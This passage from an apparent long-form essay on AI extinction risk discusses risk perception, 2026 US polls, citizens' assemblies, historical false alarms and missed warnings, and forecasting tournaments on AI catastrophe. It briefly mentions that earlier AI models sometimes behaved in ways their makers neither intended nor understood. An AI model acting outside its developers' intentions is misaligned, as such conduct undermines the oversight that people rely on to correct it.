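Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of the difference. The first, which he called dread, covers dangers that people can't control, that could kill many at once, and that fall on people other than those who benefit. The second covers dangers that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. The more dread a technology aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

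An AI catastrophe would have nearly all of these characteristics. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, made this point to Broad and Metz (2026) in *AI could possibly end humanity*. He said people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they think flying is more dangerous than driving, although it isn't. People worry greatly about AI because they neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

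Some scholars regard these reactions mainly as errors. Sunstein has argued that when people picture a terrible outcome vividly, they tend to ignore how unlikely it is. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. Slovic and others reply that the public is often responding to moral concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. On this view, it is worse to impose a danger on people than to let them choose it, and worse still if somebody else profits.

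Each side is right about some of the characteristics. It is reasonable to care whether people agreed to a risk and who gains from it. A technology's novelty is a poor reason to fear it when scientists understand it well, but a better reason when they don't, as with advanced AI.

The dispute also matters less for AI than it did for nuclear power. The experts ranked nuclear power low because it killed few people in a typical year. A 1% chance of extinction within a decade comes to 80 million expected deaths, or eight million a year, several times the number who die on the world's roads. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would therefore rank AI very high, if they accepted the 1%.

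Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the fear of AI very well either. In a YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 37% of Americans who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar pattern in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, where 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Frequent users may differ from other people in age or in how much AI news they read, so using AI may not be what worries them. But these figures don't support the idea that people would worry less if they knew the technology better.

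### What Americans said in September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that a much smaller share, 33%, saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

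The three results are closer than the headline figures suggest. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% includes 26% who called the risk moderate, while the other 37% called it significant or said that destruction was almost certain. The strongest answers alone account for 38%, 37% and 33% in the three polls. So it seems that a little over a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and that the headline figure depends mainly on whether the pollster includes people who gave intermediate answers.

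Respondents to these questions did not give probabilities, so "somewhat concerned" could describe a person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and thinks that is too high, or one who puts it at 30%. The public also worries more about other AI risks. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

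### How the options change the answer

Questions about what to do are even more sensitive to wording. The Politico poll asked whether AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. A Fox News survey of registered voters, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and a Public First survey of Americans offered differently worded choices that involved China.

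| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | four options, among them stopping until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026 | pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Fox News, December 2025 | develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% careful, 20% rapid |
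| Public First | develop AI responsibly even if countries like China take the lead, or stay at the technological frontier | 35% responsible, 43% frontier |

A campaigner for a pause could accurately cite the 48% in the Politico poll, as could an opponent who noted that only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. Many people who want less haste will evidently accept a pause if the only alternative is continuing, but prefer a slowdown when it is offered.

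The two questions about China show that answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions the downside of caution. Four in five voters chose caution when Fox News didn't say what the country might lose by it, but barely a third of respondents chose responsible development when Public First said it might mean letting China lead. The samples and dates differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

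The CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, which YouGov conducted on 16–18 September, helps explain these answers. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States must develop it faster than China does, and also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping is consistent with this, because respondents were choosing a halt only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, which presumably appeals to people who would reject a permanent halt.

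One measure keeps its support when the question includes a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. That is good evidence of broad agreement on the principle, though respondents weren't told how strict the standards would be or how long the delay would last.

### Party and ideology

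Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally worried that AI would end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

How far the parties differ depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. CBS News found that opinions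 didn't closely follow party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also gloomier about it in other ways.

If the gap keeps widening, letting the public set the acceptable risk could mean that the limit changes with each new government. That would be a poor way to manage a danger that may take decades to develop, since a lenient government might permit something its successor couldn't undo.

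### Pew's comparison of the public with AI experts

In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of the views of more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts, based mostly on answers from 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. The experts were also more willing to trust AI with important decisions, with 51% saying they would, compared with 13% of the public.

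The public and the experts agreed much more about oversight. Just over half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and just over half worried that the government would regulate AI too little. A government could therefore tighten the rules on AI companies without siding with the public against the experts.

Unequal benefit probably explains some of the disagreement about jobs, since an AI expert is more likely than a truck driver to gain from automation. Yam gave two other reasons for the public's unease. People could decide whether to use the internet, but they often don't know when they are dealing with AI. She also couldn't remember a feature film that made smartphones sinister, whereas a notable share of those who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

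SSRS (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of the public held that view that month. Pew's 2026 surveys covered only the public, and the closest expert figure on the pace of AI comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which 34% of researchers favoured slower progress. The questions differ, but the public seems keener on a slowdown than the researchers were.

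### Whether opinion follows the news

A common objection to letting the public decide is that its opinions depend on recent headlines. If so, the public would set a stricter limit on risk in a month of alarming news than in a quiet month, even if the danger were the same.

Fear of extinction does seem to change in this way. YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In early April 2023, days after well-known technologists published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, 46% of 20,810 adults were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned (YouGov 2023). The total was 43% of 1,989 adults in a YouGov poll that November, and 36% in the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs described. AI became much more capable over those 20 months, so the fall is hard to explain as a response to evidence. The British public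 may react similarly, since YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings.

Opinion about the pace of AI has been much steadier. In YouGov polls, 65% of Americans said in late May 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), and 63% said so in July. After the warnings of September, an Associated Press-NORC poll put the share at 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives didn't rise either. It was 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026) and 53% in September.

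The news affects how many people say they fear extinction, but it has had little visible effect this year on the more general wish to slow AI development. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would have better reason to act on the wish to slow down, because it is steadier.

Public opinion can also change too late. Pollsters who spoke to The Argument, an online magazine, thought it could change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and one worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. A change in opinion that comes only after a crisis can't protect people from a catastrophe that nobody survives.

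### People who have no vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If they alone decided how much risk of extinction to accept, they would be deciding for everyone else, much as a single company does now. The same would be true of any other country with a leading AI industry. Polls also can't include future generations, who would lose the most from extinction.

Voting doesn't amount to consent even within one country. If 60% of voters accept a risk of death, the other 40% face it anyway. A government also can't wait until everyone agrees, because that would give every citizen a veto.

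These objections would count against almost any way of deciding, including leaving the matter to experts or companies. They support international agreements and some extra caution on behalf of people who can't take part, but they don't show that a few executives have a better claim to decide than several hundred million voters.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

People who want the public to decide can agree that a poll answer isn't a considered judgement. They suggest giving ordinary people the time and information to form one. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions, spend several days studying balanced material and questioning rival experts, and then answer again. A citizens' assembly works similarly but ends with joint recommendations.

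South Korea used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The government had stopped construction and asked 471 citizens to study the question. At first, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to abandon them and the rest were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to finish them, and the government followed their decision. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. Nuclear power had ranked first for risk among Slovic's lay groups, but these citizens didn't simply vote according to dread.

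There is some evidence that people can weigh trade-offs about AI as well. In 2019, researchers in England held two five-day citizens' juries with 36 people in total. The researchers asked the jurors whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, if it couldn't be both. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave more weight to explanations. These are sensible distinctions, and a single poll question about "AI" would have missed them.

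Larger exercises have covered less dangerous uses of AI. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact, and most participants would let a chatbot use their past conversations to improve its answers if it told them it was doing so. Meta paid for this discussion of its own kind of product, so the favourable results should be treated with some caution. The same year, a panel of 11 members of the public followed the events around Britain's AI Safety Summit and called for a global body to govern AI.

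None of these groups had to say how much risk of extinction they would accept. Deciding that would be harder, because the choice of expert witnesses could sway the verdict, just as the choice of panel members can sway a pooled estimate. It would be fairer for the jurors to hear both sides, but they would have only a few days to study a disagreement that the experts have failed to resolve.

An assembly could avoid much of this difficulty by answering conditional questions. Its members could say how long a delay in new medicines they would accept to remove a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of extinction, without needing to know which figure was right. Their answers would give the government a threshold for action, and experts would then have to argue only about whether the risk was above it.

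## How past expert warnings turned out

A government that had decided how much risk of catastrophe to accept would still need someone to estimate the risk. That would be easier if we knew that experts usually err in one direction. If they tended to overstate the odds of disaster tenfold, for example, the government could treat a 10% estimate as about 1%.

The forum post *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* credits Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, with showing that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. The post cites no particular study, but suggests that we can adjust experts' estimates once we know how they go wrong. A commenter replied that very optimistic people are just as likely to be biased. Earlier warnings offer a rough test of who is right.

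### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, caught a type of influenza that normally infects pigs. One died, about a dozen fell ill, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. By March, investigators had found no sign that it had spread outside the camp.

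The government's advisers on immunisation met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, an official study, report that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't argue for these figures at the meeting, and the warning became more definite as it moved up the government. Three days later David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked how likely it was, an official told him the probability was unknown. Mathews took this to mean it was above zero, which he thought was enough to justify acting. The same day, he told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans.

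Mathews assumed that the virus was certain to spread and that it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. An adviser who gave each of these a 2% chance would have put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500.

Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. They stopped on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. The pandemic never arrived. According to the CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, the vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 recipients, which comes to at least 400 cases.

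The swine flu programme cost more than the $135 million. It had also taken money from school immunisation and venereal disease control, according to *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977), an early review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). A later GAO audit counted 3,329 legal claims.

This was clearly a false alarm, but it doesn't show that the advisers' odds were wrong. If they had given a 10% chance of a pandemic, we would expect none nine times out of ten. Their odds could also have justified the spending. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 69,800 and 27,500 Americans. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half the deaths in a new one. With a 2% chance of a pandemic as mild as that of 1968, the programme would save 275 lives on average, at about $490,000 each. That is nearly $3 million in today's money, still well below the value that American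 regulators put on a life. With a 20% chance of one like that of 1957, the cost would be about $19,000 per life saved. These estimates leave out the cases of paralysis, which nobody had foreseen.

The worse mistake was failing to plan for the possibility that the virus would disappear. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked when the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. CDC staff had already rejected storage because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, and air travel could spread the virus across the country in that time. Officials also feared being blamed if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. In *The Swine Flu Program*, GAO's main report, Staats (1977) recommended deciding in advance when officials would formally reconsider such a programme. By October, eight months after the discovery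 at Fort Dix, nobody had found the virus spreading among people anywhere else, which was a good reason to reconsider before the injections began.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, still defend it. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, but Sencer's own memo made that comparison in the second item on its list of facts. Their principle is reasonable for a precaution with few downsides, but officials cannot use it to decide when to stop.

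An overreaction can also make people less willing to heed the next warning. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that the episode set off a lasting backlash against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, though they admitted nobody had good information. They were certain the episode had affected the officials involved, some of whom still became visibly upset when discussing it more than a year later.

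### Mad cow disease

British officials made the opposite mistake. Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. Cattle were catching it from feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. Scientists were reassured because sheep had carried a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries with no sign that it infected people. In 1989 an expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong.

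The government banned the contaminated feed in 1988 and banned the most dangerous cattle organs from human food in 1989, though slaughterhouses didn't always follow the rules. It also spent years telling people that beef was safe. In 1990 Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, called for the slaughter of infected herds and feared that Britain could virtually lose a generation of people. A parliamentary committee dismissed him as out of touch with reality.

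On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, probably through exposure to BSE. The BSE Inquiry counted more than 80 cases by September 2000. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The government had millions of cattle destroyed, other countries banned British beef, and the crisis cost several billion pounds.

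The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that officials had mostly believed their own reassurances. Many could see a risk, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", in a passage The Independent quoted. Phillips concluded that uncertainty can justify action, and that expert committees shouldn't water down a warning to avoid alarming the public. The Southwood committee had given a warning along with its reassurance, but the public heard much more about the reassurance.

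Lacey was right that people could catch BSE but wrong about how many would die. Other experts also found the scale very hard to judge. In 2000 a group of British epidemiologists calculated that the cases so far were consistent with a final total of 63 to 136,000. The true figure was very close to the bottom of that range. Ministers had underestimated the danger a few years earlier, but a government that planned for the worst case would have overestimated the deaths several hundredfold.

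### The Space Shuttle

Experts estimated the Space Shuttle's risk in numbers that later flights could test. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have expected to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

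The managers' figure was hard to reconcile with the record of earlier rockets. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 out of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that these figures came from unmanned flights, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

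Managers also took past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. The damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, so managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. Likewise, a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them.

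NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses was 1.35. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more was less than one in a million. Feynman collected the estimates after the first accident, so hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But Columbia was lost during the 110 flights after Challenger, and the chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 900 at the managers'.

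The engineers, who were closest to the machinery, were more pessimistic than the managers and much closer to the truth. That counts against the idea that specialists always exaggerate dangers in their own field. It doesn't show that worried AI researchers are right, because the engineers had thousands of rocket flights to learn from and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The criticism of the managers applies more directly to AI. The fact that earlier models did no great harm is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, especially if those models sometimes behaved in ways their makers neither intended nor understood.

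### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA research because of a danger that nobody had observed. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They worried that bacteria given genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

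In 1976, after the conference at Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that banned the experiments it considered most dangerous and required special laboratories for many others. The rules slowed research and made it more expensive. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, Britain's former germ warfare centre, to find a secure enough laboratory. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with the company Genentech instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules didn't cover, and produced human insulin in bacteria that same year.

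Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the danger was real. They found that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In another experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had carried out countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident.

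By that standard the fears were mistaken, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the precaution did much less harm than a permanent ban would have, because the scientists treated it as temporary and looked for evidence that would let them lift it. The swine flu programme had no such plan. The biologists also had an easier task than AI researchers, because they could test, without risking an epidemic, whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory. A test of whether people can control a superintelligent system might itself cause the disaster.

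### The Year 2000 problem

The recombinant DNA rules may look unnecessary partly because scientists followed them. The Year 2000 computer problem also shows how hard it can be to judge a precaution when the disaster doesn't happen. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the problem to wide attention in a 1993 article. Others later warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs worldwide, about a third of it in the United States, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

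The Y2K flaw was real and did harm where programmers had missed it, although many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four babies with the condition were born to women who had been told their risk was low.

If the repairs worked, the quiet New Year in 2000 is only weak evidence that the Y2K danger wasn't real. Suppose we initially thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and that repairs would remove 90% of the danger. After a quiet New Year in a country that made the repairs, we should still put the chance that the danger was real at about 47%. If another country made no repairs and also had a quiet New Year, that chance would fall to about 8%, assuming a real danger would have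 left that country only a 10% chance of escaping disaster.

Countries that prepared less are the best evidence of how serious the Y2K problem was. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But they also depended less on computers and used a lot of software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

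The swine flu case is much clearer by the same test. More than 170 million Americans and nearly everyone in other countries went without the vaccine, and there was still no pandemic, so vaccination can't have been what prevented one.

People will have the same argument about AI if governments restrict it and no catastrophe follows. Supporters will say the restrictions worked and opponents will say they were pointless. A worldwide halt would be especially hard to judge because it would leave no unrestricted country for comparison.

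### Whether false alarms are common

These cases show that experts and officials can err in either direction. They can't show which error is more common, because they are famous cases that historians chose to study. People soon forget a warning that everyone ignored about a danger that never appeared, or one that led to a cheap repair. The lesson readers draw also depends on which cases they compare. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) considers the 1976 decision together with the early years of HIV, when many officials were slow to act. Someone who reads about both will probably be less inclined to think that health experts always overreact.

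We could learn little from even a random sample of five warnings. If two of the five were false alarms, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that earlier writers had described as false alarms. They found only four, including the swine flu vaccination, in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that wasn't there. In most of the others, the danger was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or regulators had never acted. The agency favours precaution, so others might classify some cases differently. The study is good evidence that people call things false alarms too readily. But we can't use it to estimate how often warnings are false, because it started from alleged false alarms rather than from warnings in general.

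No historical sample can include a warning of human extinction that came true, since nobody would be left to record it. A long list of failed extinction warnings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because we would have such a list even if the danger had been considerable each time.

Past mistakes are also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake about AI would do. The swine flu programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars and paralysed hundreds of people, far less harm than a severe pandemic would have done. A five-year halt to advanced AI could cost trillions of dollars, and if the danger turned out not to exist, it would be a far more expensive false alarm than any of these past cases.

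### What AI experts have got wrong

At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would obviously read scans better than they could within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Cantrill describes this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, which overstates what Hinton said, but the advice was still bad. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. They used AI to help read scans, but they also advised other doctors and talked to patients. Hinton admitted that year that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, though not about the direction. If medical schools had taken his advice, hospitals would now be short of radiologists.

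AI companies have raised false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards, because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation in bulk. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and released the model that November, so the decision, if it was a mistake, delayed the release by nine months.

However, forecasters have often underestimated the speed of technical progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. Forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50.3%. They expected a score of 57.1% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the best model scored 67.5%.

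The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its LEAP panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. In its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The biosecurity specialists who expected models to match expert virologists only after 2030 also underestimated progress.

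Hinton's error and the panel's are compatible. Experts can underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests and still overestimate how quickly it will change an occupation, because a test measures one ability under fixed conditions, while replacing a radiologist requires many abilities and changes in hospitals and the law.

Knowledge of the technology may not help much in predicting its broad effects on society. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement about whether AI will transform society depends more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge. People have long based predictions on that history. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists about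 AI is largely temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". If so, we can't assume that someone who judges the next model well will also judge its effect on society well.

An expert who underestimates AI progress does not necessarily underestimate the danger. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe by a given date depends on how likely sufficiently capable systems are to exist by then, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe if they do. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that such systems will exist by 2035 and a 10% chance that they will cause a catastrophe if they do, for a total of 2%. If faster progress raises the first figure to 60%, the total becomes 6%. But if research over the same period also shows that the systems are easier to control than the expert thought, and the second figure falls to 3%, the total is 1.8%, slightly below the original estimate.

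Safety doesn't necessarily improve at the same speed as ability. Steinhardt's forecasters also predicted how well image-recognition systems would resist images altered to fool them, a safety-related skill. They expected 70.4% accuracy, but the best system reached only 66.6%, while mathematics improved much faster than they had expected. If that pattern continued, the expert's second figure might rise instead of falling, and at 20% the total would be 12%. The LEAP panel's record is therefore a good reason to expect capable systems sooner than its members do, but we can't use it to work out how much to raise or lower their estimates of catastrophe.

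## Whether evidence and argument bring the estimates together

We can't tell from past mistakes which way to correct an expert's estimate of AI risk. But people who disagree might move closer together if they had time to argue or got new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the effect of argument twice, first in a large tournament and then with a smaller group that focused on AI.

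### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters (89, according to The Irish Times), and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

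*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, who argued again before giving new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. Because waiting until 2100 to pay the winners was impractical, the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

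The AI specialists and superforecasters didn't converge. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

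People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of a person's estimate for AI therefore seems to come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, and arguments about AI alone are unlikely to change that part.

The tournament was an imperfect test of persuasion. Fifty-one percent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also more likely to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common (42% versus 9%). Participants argued mostly in written comments. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

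The form of the question may also strongly affect the estimates. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about these risks or about probabilities. But even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups.

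### Whether the more accurate forecasters worry less

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how worried they were. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

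The specialists did better on AI, though. Across four tests of AI ability, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally should now trust the specialists about two and a half times as much as the superforecasters on the speed of AI, if they count the four results as one piece of evidence because all four reflect the same rapid progress.

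That is not enough reason to trust them on extinction. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in green energy, and there both groups were too optimistic. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect more of technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in one field but less accurate in the other.

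A check based on 38 questions, many of them about slow trends or unlikely events, could easily have missed a weak link between accuracy and worry. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

For now, a good forecasting record doesn't favour either side. The Irish Times mentions another group of nine expert forecasters, who in 2023 put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The later deadline explains some of the difference between their estimate and the superforecasters' figures, but probably not most of it.

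### Eight weeks of argument

Alexander suspected that many participants in the tournament had barely met the arguments about AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute responded with a study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, to put it above 10%.

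The sceptics began by reading material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds about the main dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

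The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

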